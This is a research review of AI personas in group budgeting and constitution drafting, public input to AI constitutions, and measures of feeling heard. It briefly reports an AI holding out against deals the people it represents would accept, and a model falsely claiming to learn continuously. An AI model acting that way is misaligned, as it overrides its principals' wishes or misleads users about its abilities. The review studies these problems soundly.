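Current models calculate much better, but their judgements still don't match people's. Han and colleagues compared seven models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, with 150 people who had answered the same questions about sharing pirate treasure. People judged their own share acceptable 73% of the time, compared with 30% for GPT-5.6 Terra. When a swap that benefited both sides was available, models took it over 80% of the time and people less than half the time. Some people also accepted swaps that helped someone else at their own expense, which most models never did.

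The wording of the question influenced these judgements more than prompts designed to make the models generous or selfish, which mostly had no consistent effect. In their written reasoning, three open models usually tested for proportionality or envy when asked whether a share was acceptable, but usually calculated their own gain when asked whether to swap. The same persona might therefore apply different standards depending on whether it is asked "Do you accept this budget?" or "Would you change this budget?"

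Han and colleagues warn that a model with a strict standard may hold out for a stronger guarantee and reject deals that the people it represents would have accepted. For example, Ann, Bob and Cara might all be content with 60/40, while an AI member with a strict standard keeps the discussion going.

#### Ethical frameworks in a hospital

*Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (Chaki, Gourru and Velcin, 2026) tested more detailed personas. Two AI agents debated for three rounds how to allocate intensive-care beds, ventilators, drugs, nursing time and surgery among eight patients. One agent could consult documents on an ethical framework, and the other had no framework. The researchers repeated this with 50 sets of patients. The table shows the scores for the final proposals of the agents with a framework.

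| Agent's framework | Expected survival gain (higher is better) | Inequality (lower is better) | Share of needs met for the worst-off patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 5.17 | 0.268 | 0.504 |
| Egalitarian | 5.11 | 0.264 | 0.673 |
| Rawlsian (maximin) | 4.94 | 0.302 | 0.668 |
| Prioritarian | 5.54 | 0.227 | 0.743 |
| Care ethics | 5.40 | 0.131 | 0.703 |

Prioritarianism gives extra weight to gains for disadvantaged people, and care ethics emphasises attention to vulnerable people. The utilitarian agent ranked third on expected survival, the egalitarian agent ranked third on equality, and the Rawlsian agent ranked fourth on the position of the worst-off. Chaki and colleagues infer that the models lean towards prioritarian views regardless of their instructions.

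Another possible explanation is the scoring, which counts a patient's need as met if the patient receives any amount of the resource. An agent that gives everyone a little of each drug and a few nursing hours therefore scores well on all three measures, whatever its principles. The experiment still shows that a label such as "Rawlsian" doesn't guarantee the best result for the worst-off.

The final proposals of the agent without a framework also depended on its opponent. In those proposals, the worst-off patient had 37% of their needs met after a debate with the Rawlsian agent and 66% after one with the prioritarian agent. So a persona can shift another member's position, though not necessarily in the direction one would expect from its name. Both members were AIs, and people might be harder to persuade.

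### Values and manner

"Egalitarian" describes what an AI argues for, while "supportive" or "assertive" describes how it argues. An experimenter who changes both at once can't tell which one affected the group's decision. A model told to be egalitarian might also write more warmly, and group members might accept its budget because they like its tone.

An AI member's manner alone can change a group's discussion. In *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, Yan, Han and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 905 people to groups of three, some of which included one or two AI members. The AI members either encouraged others and sought agreement (supportive) or challenged them and dissented (contrarian). Groups chatted for ten minutes about a survival problem, an ethical dilemma or a piece of creative writing, and people didn't know that a teammate might be an AI. Contrarian members lowered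 psychological safety and discussion quality, while supportive members improved discussion quality and left psychological safety unchanged.

The personas had no standard for dividing anything, so these effects are not evidence about egalitarian or utilitarian values. They do show how much an AI's manner could confound a comparison of those values. A utilitarian AI that argues for giving Ann and Bob nothing has to disagree with two of the three residents, who may react more to the disagreement than to the principle. Anthis and colleagues likewise found that long-winded, uncooperative delegates gained influence for whatever budget their users wanted.

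Personas can also describe a voter's own wishes rather than a standard for everyone. In *LLM Voting*, Yang, Dailisan and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 vote on how to spend 60,000 Swiss francs on 24 city projects in Zurich, and compared the votes with those of 180 students. The researchers built personas from the students' survey answers, such as a student from the north of the city who strongly preferred transport projects and didn't care about cost. They prompted each model to vote for projects it would personally like.

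Personas reduced some of the models' biases and brought their votes closer to the students'. But Yang and colleagues warn that AI voters may produce less diverse results. Their personas work like brief instructions to a delegate. A transport lover can be a utilitarian or an egalitarian, and the prompt would not specify which budget such a voter should support if they also had to consider other people's gains.

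### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned egalitarian or utilitarian AI members to human groups dividing a budget. The closest match is *Ethics Training Agents* (2026), in which AI characters with fixed ethical perspectives discuss new technologies with groups of people. One character, for example, stresses duties and worst cases. The groups met to learn about ethics and had no money to divide. The researchers listed the ideas each character should contribute at every stage and checked that pilot participants could recognise its perspective, which an experiment on budgets would also need to do.

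In the human experiment by Anthis and colleagues, people divided budgets in discussion with AI agents. The researchers gave the agents life stories and varied the process, but not the agents' standard of fairness. The existing studies show that people care about distribution, that models apply standards unreliably and that an AI's manner affects a group. They do not show whether an egalitarian AI makes a human group's budget more equal.

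The pool and the bus could serve as the task if Cara's gain per unit were cut from 3 to a third. With a gain of 3, the maximin split is 75/25. The residents' favourite budgets already average 67/33, so an egalitarian AI that persuaded everyone would move the result by only 8 points, which chance could easily hide. With a gain of a third, the maximin split is 25/75 and the utilitarian split is 100/0, so the two personas would pull the group in opposite directions, towards budgets 42 and 33 points from the residents' average.

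The researchers would give some groups an egalitarian AI and others a utilitarian one. Each kind would be supportive in half of its groups and contrarian in the other half. All the AIs should write messages of the same length and have the same label, since Godazgar and colleagues found that people bargained differently with players labelled as AI. Before the discussion, the researchers should ask each AI for its preferred split to check that it applies its standard correctly. Private ballots after the discussion would show whether members believed in the result.

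Other groups would need an AI with no assigned standard, and others no AI at all. A model without a persona isn't neutral. *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026) tested models in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to divide a sum and both get nothing if the other refuses. On average, GPT-5 mini offered 7.5% of the money and a small Llama model 67.9%. A larger Llama model offered about 92% of $10 to another AI when it played for itself, but about 20% when it advised a person. These offers partly reflect the risk of refusal, so they don't show how a model would divide money among other people. They are still a reason to measure each model's default before attributing a result to a persona, particularly since Parisi and colleagues reported unrequested shifts in charity shares.

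The researchers would also have to state their measure of success in advance. When Cara gains a third of a unit, the maximin budget gives everyone 25, for a total of 75. The utilitarian budget gives Ann and Bob 100 each and Cara nothing, for a total of 200. If the group chooses the egalitarian AI's budget, the lowest gain rises but the total falls, so whether the result counts as a success depends on the measure.

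A group could also use the standards without making an AI a participant. *KITA AI* (Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which AI agents with different backgrounds and ethical views debate a policy. Each objection must quote the argument it attacks, and an unanswered objection counts as conceded. The system then reports the remaining disagreements and assesses each proposal under several value systems, including the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals. The people responsible for the policy can compare the results and decide for themselves.

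Mayoral-Macau and colleagues haven't tested whether such reports improve a human group's decision. They acknowledge that the debates carry the biases of the underlying models and warn against treating the output as a consultation with the public. The standards a report uses, or its estimates of who gains what, could still influence a town's decision. But residents would see those standards and estimates in writing, and Ann could object to the figure for Cara before anyone used it to divide the money.

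## Drafting a constitution with AI

A constitution is harder to correct than a town's annual budget, and it governs decisions that nobody has faced yet. A group writing a joint statement on the voting age can stop once enough members endorse the wording, but a constitution requires agreement on many clauses, and two clauses that everyone supports can still conflict. If one requires openness and another protects privacy, someone will eventually ask for a record that must be released under the first and withheld under the second.

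The group also has to choose what to leave out. If a constitution doesn't cover a question, whoever applies the text will still have to answer it. In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo (2026) compares AI models to judges. Judges look first to written rules and earlier cases, and when several answers fit these equally well, they choose based on considerations such as justice or policy. Models face the same choice when they apply written principles to unforeseen requests.

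The main experiments concern constitutions for AI systems. Constitutional AI is a training method from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. A model first learns from answers revised to fit a written list of principles. An AI then compares pairs of answers and picks the one that better fits a principle, and these choices replace human ratings in further training. The developer usually writes the list.

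### A constitution from a public vote

Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, had the public write the constitution. They recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population on age, gender, income and geography. They admitted only people who said they had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilots without this filter attracted more spam. The researchers assumed that the filter caused little bias because 58% of Americans already knew of ChatGPT, but people can know of ChatGPT without having read about generative AI or discussed it.

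Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own for others to vote on. They did not discuss the statements with one another. The researchers supplied 21 "seed" statements as examples, seven of them based on Anthropic's own constitution. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. After the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and statements they considered offensive or irrelevant, 275 remained. They removed, for example, a statement that the AI should report illegal activity, which the model had no means of doing.

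#### Agreement across opinion groups

Polis sorts people into groups according to how they vote. It found two groups, of 708 and 386 people, which add up to slightly more than the reported number of participants. Huang and colleagues then gave each statement a score called group-aware consensus:

GAC = *P*(agree in group A) × *P*(agree in group B).

Each factor is the estimated chance that a random member of that group agrees. To choose a cut-off, the researchers counted 95 separate ideas in Anthropic's constitution and took the highest-scoring public statements until they had the same number. The lowest qualifying score was 0.723.

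A statement with 86% support in each group scores 0.74 and qualifies, but one supported by everyone in group A and 70% of group B scores 0.70 and fails, despite having 89% support overall. Since a "pass" vote counts against a statement as much as a "disagree" vote, 107 members of the smaller group, about a tenth of all participants, could exclude a statement that everyone else supported.

The scores are also less precise than they look because participants voted on only a fraction of the statements. Each statement received at most about 140 votes on average, around 50 of them from the smaller group. With 50 votes, an estimate of 85% agreement has a standard error of about five points, so statements near the cut-off could easily have fallen on the other side by chance.

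#### From statements to principles

The researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions for comparing two answers. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful", and ten statements about bias and objectivity became four. Merging kept repeated ideas from getting extra weight, but it also discarded a sign of how much people cared about them. The finished text had 75 principles, some of them very vague, such as choosing the response that is "most acceptable" or "more convenient".

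About half of the concepts in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public version put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and described good behaviour more often than it prohibited bad behaviour. Four of Anthropic's 58 principles concern offence or harm to people from non-Western or less industrialised cultures. None of the public's principles mention these people, although the participants, who were all in the United States, could vote on a seed statement about respecting non-Western perspectives.

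### Two values without an order of priority

Two contradictory statements were among those that failed for lack of agreement across the groups. One would have the AI put the common good ahead of individual preferences or rights, and the other would have it put personal responsibility and individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. Both were seed statements, so participants were responding to a conflict that the researchers had introduced.

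The finished constitution still includes a principle about encouraging the common good and another about respecting human autonomy. Participants could agree on both values but not on which comes first. If a user asks whether to skip a vaccine that mainly protects other people, both principles apply, and the text doesn't rank them. Huang and colleagues left such trade-offs to the model, so its answer won't be one that the participants chose. The researchers acknowledge that resolving these trade-offs needs much more human input.

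A cross-group rule tends to produce this result. Polis forms its groups from people's votes, so the statements that divide participants most also do the most to define the groups. Multiplying the two groups' agreement then penalises those statements. The researchers had labelled eight of their seed statements as potentially controversial, and only the one about conspiracy theories has a clear counterpart in the constitution. The other seven include statements on free speech, the needs of marginalised communities and support for democracy.

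Huang and colleagues also report low polarisation across the 275 statements, with a median of 0.25 on an index where 0 means everyone voted the same way and 1 means an even split. They suggest that public participation could transcend partisan divides. But the median depends on which statements people submit. Fifty more statements in favour of honesty and kindness would lower it without bringing anyone closer to agreement on liberty and the common good. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), an analysis of PRISM, a dataset of people's preferences about AI, describes the idea of one model aligned to everyone as an "illusion of consensus". It found open disagreement about guardrails and about how humanlike an AI should be. The two findings are compatible if people agree on most principles but disagree on a few important ones.

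### How the trained model behaved

The researchers trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. The two did about equally well on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, and people who chatted with both found them about equally helpful. The model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, including disability. Because the researchers trained only one model on each constitution, it is unclear how much these scores would vary between training runs.

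The result for harmlessness is hard to interpret. The model trained on Anthropic's constitution scored 22 points and the other model scored 0, a barely significant difference. The score is labeled harmlessness in the paper's text but harmfulness in its table, and the table's label would reverse the finding.

On a test that compares a model's political opinions with those of Americans, the model trained on the public constitution scored two to three percentage points lower for every political group. The researchers attribute this to the model declining more often to give an opinion. If so, the participants got the impartial model they had asked for, and the lower score doesn't show that the process failed. None of the tests directly measured whether the model followed its constitution.

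Some answers show how a short principle can produce a bad response in a case its supporters may not have considered. One principle favours the response that is "least scary", and the model trained on the public constitution refused to tell a scary story when a user asked for one. Another favours responses that show learning from mistakes. When a user asked whether the model could learn new things, it claimed to be learning continuously and getting smarter with more data. The model trained on Anthropic's constitution correctly replied that it could not. The public constitution also has several principles about honesty, so in this case one popular principle seems to have outweighed others.

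### Public input since then

OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme funded similar experiments. *Positive Alignment* (2026) also describes a 2023 exercise that the Collective Intelligence Project organised for OpenAI, in which a comparably large group ranked AI risks and priorities for governance. The Project had worked with Anthropic on the public constitution. More recently, in *Beyond Preferences* (2026), 51 people compared two constitutions generated by algorithms, and 50 others judged individual principles from them. Participants said separately what they would want for themselves and what would suit the US population, a distinction the Polis vote did not make.

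Developers don't seem to have given the public a lasting role. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) finds clear evidence that major companies have explored democratic methods but no sign of meaningful adoption. Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 is about eighty pages long and relies more on ethical reasoning than on prohibitions. A long argument like this would be hard for people to vote on one sentence at a time, unlike a list of 275 one-sentence statements.

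### A statement for each large group

*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) points out that the method of Huang and colleagues does not formally guarantee representation. The paper suggests choosing a constitution the way one would elect a committee, with values as the candidates. Voting theorists have long studied how to make committees proportional, so that a minority gets some of the seats.

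*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to statements that a language model writes. Its process produces a slate of statements, each expressing a different view, whereas the Habermas Machine looks for one statement that the whole group can endorse. If a slate of *k* statements represents *n* people, any like-minded group of at least *n*/*k* people is entitled to one of them.

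They call their guarantee balanced justified representation. It requires a way of matching each person to one statement, with equal numbers of people per statement (up to rounding), that leaves no large group with a shared complaint. Let *u*ᵢ(*s*) be how well statement *s* captures person *i*'s view, and let *ω*(*i*) be the statement matched to that person. A group *S* of at least *n*/*k* people has a complaint if some possible statement *α* and some level *θ* satisfy

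*u*ᵢ(*α*) ≥ *θ* and *u*ᵢ(*ω*(*i*)) < *θ* for everyone in *S*.

In other words, they would all give *α* at least a certain rating, and they all give the statements they received a lower rating than that. *α* can be any possible statement, including one that nobody has proposed.

#### An example with 100 people and five statements

With 100 people and five statements, a group needs 20 members to have a claim to one of them. Suppose 60 people want an AI to put the common good first, 20 want it to put individual liberty first, and 20 want it to explain both sides and let the user decide. Everyone rates a statement of their own view 6 out of 6 and statements of the other views 1.

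A slate of five statements in favour of the common good would fail because the 20 supporters of liberty would rate every statement on it at 1, while all of them would give 6 to a statement of their own view. Under the cross-group rule, by contrast, all three views would fail if the supporters of each formed their own opinion group, because each statement would have no support in the other two groups.

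Fish and colleagues' process builds the slate one statement at a time. A language model searches for a statement and a group of 20 people such that the group's lowest rating of the statement is as high as possible. The process adds that statement to the slate, sets those 20 people aside and repeats the search with the rest. In this example, the common-good view gets three statements, which may be identical, and each of the other views gets one. Everyone gets a statement they rate at 6.

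If one supporter of liberty switched to the common good, the remaining 19 would lose their claim. The first four statements would satisfy 60 supporters of the common good and the 20 people who want both sides explained. The fifth would have to cover the 19 and the remaining supporter of the common good. Because the process maximises the lowest rating among them, it would favour wording that this one person could also accept, and the 19 might get a vague compromise.

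The guarantee is also weaker than it may sound, because a group has a complaint only if all its members rate the statements they are matched to too low. Matching just one supporter of liberty to a liberty statement can therefore be enough to remove the complaint of a group of exactly 20. The process usually does better than this minimum because it looks for statements that 20 people rate highly.

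#### The trial on abortion policy

Fish and colleagues tested the process on abortion, a subject on which a single consensus statement would probably have little substance. One hundred US residents described their views at length, and GPT-4o used their answers to write five statements and predict people's ratings. When two real ratings differed, the predictions put them in the right order 86.7% of the time.

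A second sample of 100 people then rated the five statements. The researchers matched each person to one statement, with equal numbers per statement, and 84 people said theirs captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", the top two of seven levels. Only one person chose a level below "well". This is good evidence that five statements can describe the range of opinion on a divisive subject, but it doesn't show that people would accept the other four statements or agree to be governed by the slate.

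The mathematical guarantee assumes that the model predicts ratings perfectly and always finds the best statement. A follow-up also titled *Generative Social Choice* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) extends the guarantee to models that make mistakes. It also allows slates that mix long and short statements, with the aim that any given share of people controls about the same share of the words.

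#### Disagreement inside a constitution

A slate can contain contradictory statements because it describes what people think, but a constitution with both a liberty clause and a common-good clause would give an AI incompatible instructions. Each clause of a constitution also usually covers one aspect of behaviour, whereas Fish and colleagues designed each statement to express a person's whole view of a topic. They warn that if each statement covered only one aspect, and several statements together represented each person, the slate would fill up with vague, inoffensive statements. The public constitution's many principles favouring honesty and kindness suggest that the same can happen to constitutions.

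*Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to keep the disagreement in the text. Each clause would be marked "settled", "contested" or "underdetermined" (meaning the drafters deliberately left a question open). A contested clause would have a main version and at least one minority version with equal standing, along with a record of who supported each and why. A clause would count as contested only if the disagreement was about values, persisted after informed discussion and came from an identifiable part of the public. The same committee would draft every version, so that minority versions were written as carefully as the main one.

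The dispute between liberty and the common good might qualify, but the Polis participants never discussed it, so nobody knows whether they would still disagree after doing so. The proposal also doesn't specify what a model should do with a contested clause. Beltoft and colleagues suggest that, depending on where the model is used, it could describe both positions, follow the main version by default or refer the matter to a person.

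They tested the procedure only in a simulation, with 1,000 artificial citizens and a committee of 50. Even under the most damaging attack, it reliably kept harmful clauses to a tenth of the text or less as long as no more than 55% of citizens acted in bad faith. But AI developers held half of the committee's seats, and the simulation assumed that they were all honest. It also gave every clause a hidden label as harmful or harmless, which honest members usually recognised. The simulation therefore tested resistance to sabotage, and gives little evidence of how the procedure would handle honest disagreement about what counts as harm.

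### AI personas as lawmakers

In *Can AI agents make law?*, Ricaud and Galushko (2026) had AI personas draft a constitution for an imagined nation of AI agents, with no people in the debate. They ran 40 sessions with models from six families. In each session, one model played every part: an Idealist, a Pragmatist, a Libertarian, a Communitarian, a Digital Rights Expert and a neutral Secretary. Half of the sessions added an authoritarian called the Hegemon. The personas proposed articles separately, then criticised and defended them. The Secretary drafted a text, and the others voted on each clause.

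The 40 constitutions contained 627 clauses. All 40 constitutions banned "digital slavery", and 38 regulated the termination of agents. Rights to due process and bans on deceptive designs appeared in about 88%. This agreement is weak evidence of independent judgement, because a single model supplied all the voices in each session, and the researchers trace much of the agreement to the task prompt.

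The personas' main disagreement was between the Libertarian and the Communitarian, over whether rights are unconditional or come with duties to others. The cross-group rule had removed a similar disagreement from the public constitution. The Libertarian voted against 14.9% of clauses and the Communitarian against 1.9%. The Hegemon voted against the most, 25.4%, but had no measurable effect on the themes of the texts. In two model families it voted for every clause, so those sessions had no real opponent.

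The Digital Rights Expert supplied 36% of the clauses that the researchers could trace to a first proposal, more than twice the share of any other persona. The researchers attribute this to its being listed first in every session, because the file names were in alphabetical order. But it could also consult documents on digital rights that the other regular debaters lacked, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations. In the budget discussions studied by Anthis and colleagues, later speakers had more influence, so any advantage from speaking order probably depends on the procedure.

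#### New combinations and missing decisions

To measure novelty, Ricaud and Galushko compared the wording of each clause with 187 national constitutions, three human-rights documents and five documents on digital rights and AI regulation. Most clauses combined a familiar legal idea with a fact about AI. For example, one clause resembled the privacy of a home, giving each agent an encrypted space to which it alone held the keys. Only one clause was extremely far from all of these documents. It let an agent use at most 2% of its computing power per day to copy itself, and required other agents to approve most copying. The measure reflects vocabulary as well as ideas, so technical terms can make an old idea look new. Debate did not make the proposals more novel.

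The texts were weakest where someone had to work out the consequences of a new situation. Of 86 clauses on ending an agent, only 18 specified who could do it. Of 49 on agents changing themselves, 41 granted a right to do so, but none distinguished between learning from experience and rewriting one's own goals. Many clauses required an agent's consent before someone altered it, but none addressed whether that consent would still bind the altered agent. Ricaud and Galushko conclude that the personas can assist human lawmakers but can't replace them. The format may have made the drafts look worse, since the Secretary had to compress each constitution into two to four articles, which left little room for procedures and remedies.

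Human decisions also shaped the results. The task presented humans as visitors to a world owned by AIs, and only 13 of the 40 constitutions mentioned them. The choice of model mattered too, since one model family devoted half of its clauses to freedom of thought and expression and another only 12%.

### People and AI drafting together

Few experiments appear to have people and AI members draft rules in the same session. *Internal vs. External* (2026), like the study by Ricaud and Galushko, uses only AI agents, which propose amendments to the rules of a simulated society. Huang and colleagues had people propose and vote on statements, but human researchers edited them. In the trial by Fish and colleagues, one sample of people described their views, the AI wrote the slate, and a second sample rated it. None of these studies tested what happens when a person and an AI argue over a clause.

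The first persona on the list may have an advantage, so researchers could start by randomly putting either a person's draft or an AI's first and counting how often each one's wording survives. They should then give each person a case that the clause doesn't mention and ask privately how the clause applies. If two people approve the same words about liberty and the common good but decide the vaccine question differently, they haven't agreed on a rule.

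## Measuring whether participants feel heard

People can approve a constitution, a budget or a joint statement without feeling heard, but feeling heard may affect whether they take part again. In *Feeling heard*, Roos, Postmes and Koudenburg (2023) asked 1,000 people in the United States about a conversation they remembered. Those who had felt less heard were more inclined to avoid another conversation with the same people, and feeling heard predicted this better than any of 15 other variables, including trust and liking.

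Suppose three donors are deciding how to divide money among charities, and one wants half of it to go to orphans' homes. The other two ask her detailed questions, restate her reasons correctly, and still vote for 20%. She may feel heard, although she dislikes the result, disagrees with it and had no influence on it. A donor in another group says nothing and gets exactly the split he wanted, because the others wanted it too. He is satisfied and agrees with the result, but nobody heard him and he had no influence on it. If a questionnaire measured only satisfaction, his group would appear to have listened better than hers.

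### A scale for feeling heard

Roos and her co-authors divide feeling heard into five parts: a chance to speak, attention from the others, their empathy, their respect, and a sense that everyone understands one another. They wrote 16 items, tested them on 194 Dutch adults, and kept eight. People rate each item from 1 (completely disagree) to 5 (completely agree). For each part, the table gives one item from the final scale in *Feeling heard*.

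| Part | Item, after "In this conversation…" |
|---|---|
| Voice | "I could say what I really wanted to say" |
| Attention | "the other listened to what I said" |
| Empathy | "the other tried to put him/herself in my shoes" |
| Respect | "the other treated me with respect" |
| Common ground | "we understood each other" |

The scale also has a central item, "In this conversation, I felt heard by the other(s)", which alone accounted for 56% of the variance in the Dutch scores and 50% in the American ones. A study with room for only one question could reasonably use it.

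People hardly distinguished the five parts when they rated them. Someone who rated attention highly nearly always rated respect highly too, so the scale works as a single score and can't reliably show which part went wrong. In a discussion with an AI facilitator, for example, members might be invited to speak often but get very little attention from one another, and they could still rate both similarly.

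Respondents also mixed up feeling heard with getting their way. When Roos and colleagues asked the Dutch participants why they had felt heard, nearly half mentioned some kind of effort by the other person, such as acting on a request. One participant felt unheard because a supervisor "stood firm". The researchers leave success out of their definition because a person can lose an argument and still feel heard. They measured success separately, with items such as "I got what I aimed for in this conversation". Using both scores, an analyst can check whether some people felt more heard than others who came equally close to getting what they wanted.

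Before researchers use the scale in groups that include an AI, they need to ask its question twice, once about the people and once about the AI. The current wording, "the others", could mean the people, the AI or both, so a member whom the AI thanked but the people ignored wouldn't know how to answer.

High scores are also normal. The Dutch participants averaged 3.9 for their most recent online conversation, and the charity donors studied by Parisi and colleagues averaged 4.5 without any AI. If most members already give a 4 or a 5, even a very good facilitator can't raise the average much. Scores also vary with status. In the American survey, people averaged 3.6 when they considered the other person an equal and about 3.2 when either side had more authority, so a study of managers and their staff should report the two groups separately.

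### Fairness ratings and influence

Many studies measure procedural justice, the fairness of how a decision was made, with a scale that the management researcher Jason Colquitt published in 2001. QIC-WD's *Organizational Justice*, a guide to workplace measures, gives examples of this kind of item, in which employees rate how fully they could express their "views and feelings during those procedures" and how far the procedures were "free of bias". Another of Colquitt's items concerns influence over the outcome, so an average of all the items mixes having a say with having an effect. A study of AI in groups should report the item on expressing views separately from the item on influence.

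Colquitt's review *Organizational Justice* reports that hundreds of studies have found perceived fairness to be distinct from satisfaction with the outcome. According to *An integrative framework* (Brockner and Wiesenfeld, 1996), people's satisfaction with a decision depends more on the fairness of the result, while their opinion of the institution that made it depends more on the fairness of the procedure. A town that wants residents to trust its budget process has good reason to measure both.

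Colquitt et al. (2015) point out that people using the 2001 scale rate how far a procedure followed the rules of fairness but not how far it broke them. Someone who never got to speak and someone whose words the AI misreported could both give the lowest rating. In the charity experiment, GPT-5 mini entered one member's 20% for the wrong charity. A direct question, such as "Did the AI misstate your view?", would catch such a mistake if the member noticed it.

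#### A chance to speak after the decision

*Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (Lind, Kanfer and Earley, 1990) tested whether people value a chance to speak only because it might change the result. Some students could give their opinion before an experimenter set a goal for their work, some only afterwards, and others not at all. Those who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but those who spoke when it was too late to change the goal thought it fairer than those who never spoke did.

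The students who spoke after the decision could not influence it, but their fairness ratings still rose. People in a real group could therefore give a process a high fairness rating even if they had no influence. One likely explanation is that an invitation to speak shows respect, which people value in itself. There is nothing wrong with that, but an organisation could exploit it. Language models make interviews very cheap, so a company could decide on redundancies, have a chatbot interview every employee the next day, and then report that staff considered the process fair.

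People may not have to speak to think a procedure is fair. In *Action or opportunity*, a laboratory experiment with 100 students, the opportunity to speak predicted how fair people thought the procedure was, while actually speaking did not. Most experiments on voice took place in Western countries, so its effects may be weaker where people expect less of a say.

Participants can also report feeling heard when no one listened. Collins (2022), in *When listening is spoken*, notes that people have to show they are listening through nods, replies and paraphrases, and that they can fake these signs. An AI facilitator can paraphrase every message within seconds, and members might feel heard because of the paraphrase even if no one else in the group reads it.

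Outside observers' ratings can't simply replace the members' own, though. *Feeling Heard* (2021), an interview study of 41 bank employees, cites growing evidence that speakers' idea of good listening often differs from that of listeners and researchers. Only members can report whether they felt heard, but researchers have to look at the transcript and the result to find out what happened to a member's contribution.

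### Who speaks, and how much

The simplest behavioural measure is each member's share of the messages and words. Researchers often summarise the inequality by the variance of the message counts, which is a poor choice because it depends on how many messages the group sends. Suppose one group's members send 9, 4 and 2 messages and another's send 18, 8 and 4. The shares are 60%, 27% and 13% in both groups, but the variance is 8.7 in the first and 34.7 in the second. A facilitator that halved everyone's messages would therefore appear to make the discussion far more equal.

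A measure based on shares avoids this. If *p*ᵢ is member *i*'s share of the messages and the group has *n* members, let

*I* = (*n*(*p*₁² + *p*₂² + … + *p*ₙ²) − 1) / (*n* − 1).

*I* is 0 when everyone sends the same number of messages and 1 when one person sends them all. Both groups in the example score 0.17.

In the charity experiment, the variance was 2.22 without an AI and 2.14 with the principles facilitator, but members also sent fewer messages with the facilitator, 14 per discussion against 15. If each member's share of the messages had stayed the same, that drop alone would have cut the variance to about 1.93. Relative to how much people said, participation may therefore have been slightly less equal with the facilitator. This calculation is rough because it uses averages over all the groups, and the difference could easily be chance. Still, the result makes it even less likely that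 the facilitator balanced the discussion.

Chance also makes short discussions look unequal. If every message were equally likely to come from any member, *I* would average 1/*N* for a discussion of *N* messages, which is 0.07 for 15 messages and 0.03 for 30. The same split of messages among members is therefore stronger evidence of real inequality in the longer discussion. Researchers should compare groups that sent similar numbers of messages, or at least report the totals.

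They should also calculate *I* for words, since someone can send nine messages reading "ok" and contribute little. They also need to decide whether to include the AI in the calculation. With the summarising facilitator, the three donors wrote 128 words in total and the AI wrote 186. Even if the donors had written equal amounts, each would have supplied only 14% of the words. It makes sense to report the inequality among the people and, separately, the AI's share of the total.

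Equal shares of the discussion aren't always desirable. On a hiring committee, a member who knows the decisive fact may need to say more than the others, and someone who agrees with the first speaker may have little to add.

### What happens to a member's points

A member can speak as much as everyone else and still have no effect, so researchers should also measure uptake, which is how often other members respond to or build on what someone said. They could list the separate points each member makes and count how many another person later answers, questions or uses:

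uptake for member *i* = points by *i* that another person takes up / all points by *i*.

An objection should count as uptake, because objecting to an argument requires attending to it, but a reply like "Good point, anyway" should not. Coders should count the AI's repetitions of members' points separately. Otherwise, a facilitator that summarises everything would give every member a perfect uptake score, even if the members ignored one another. As far as possible, coders should be kept from knowing or guessing which groups had an AI.

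Uptake still isn't influence. The two donors who questioned the orphans' supporter took up her points and then voted against her. To measure influence on a budget, researchers can adapt the ratio for detecting dominance by an AI. If *x* is the share of the money that the member wanted for one charity, *o* the average that the others wanted, and *r* the final share, then

*v* = (*r* − *o*) / (*x* − *o*)

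is how far the result moved from the others' position towards hers. If she wanted 60% for the orphans, the others averaged 30% and the group settled on 40%, *v* is one third. That is what a plain average of three opening positions would give her, so she gained nothing from the discussion beyond her vote. At 30%, *v* would be 0. The ratio becomes unstable when her position is close to the others', and it should then be left out.

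The other members might also have moved towards her view for reasons of their own. Anthis and colleagues accounted for this in their study of delegates by checking how close budgets came to a person's wishes in groups where that person had no delegate. With an AI mediator, researchers can also rerun the drafting several times without one member's opinion and see whether the statement changes. If it doesn't, that member had no influence on the draft, even if she felt well represented.

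That feeling is still worth measuring when the group produces a text. OvertonBench, a benchmark by Poole-Dayan and colleagues (2025), uses people's ratings of how well an AI's answer represents their view. It groups people by viewpoint and scores the answer by the share of viewpoints whose holders feel represented. Suppose eight of ten members support a trial of voting at 16 and feel represented by a statement, while the two opponents don't. The statement then represents 80% of the members but only one of the two viewpoints. The benchmark was built for answers to individual questions, so applying it to group statements is an extension. It would also count someone as represented if the text happened to match their view, even if they never took part.

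### The quality of the discussion

The Discourse Quality Index measures whether people give reasons and treat one another's arguments with respect. Steenbergen and three colleagues published it in 2003, drawing on Habermas's ideas about discussion, and researchers have used it widely to code political debates. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* adapts it to online chat. A language model checks whether each message is relevant to the policy under discussion, then scores the relevant ones on seven dimensions. The researchers compared the model's scores with human raters' scores on a sample of messages.

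| Dimension | What earns the highest score | Top score | Correlation with human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | Responding to others' points | 1 | 0.57 |
| Level of justification | At least two complete reasons | 3 | 0.74 |
| Content of justifications | Appealing to the common good | 2 | 0.31 |
| Respect for groups | Something positive about the people affected | 2 | 0.05 |
| Respect for demands | Something positive about others' proposals | 2 | 0.61 |
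| Respect for counterarguments | Acknowledging and valuing an objection | 3 | 0.49 |
| Constructive politics | Proposing common ground on the policy itself | 2 | 0.63 |

Across 89 relevant messages, the model's total score correlated with the human score at 0.70, which is good enough for comparing large sets of groups but not for judging a single message. The model matched human scores best on reasons and worst on respect for groups, partly because most messages get the same middling score for respect. The index is therefore less dependable on respect, which matters more than reasons for feeling heard.

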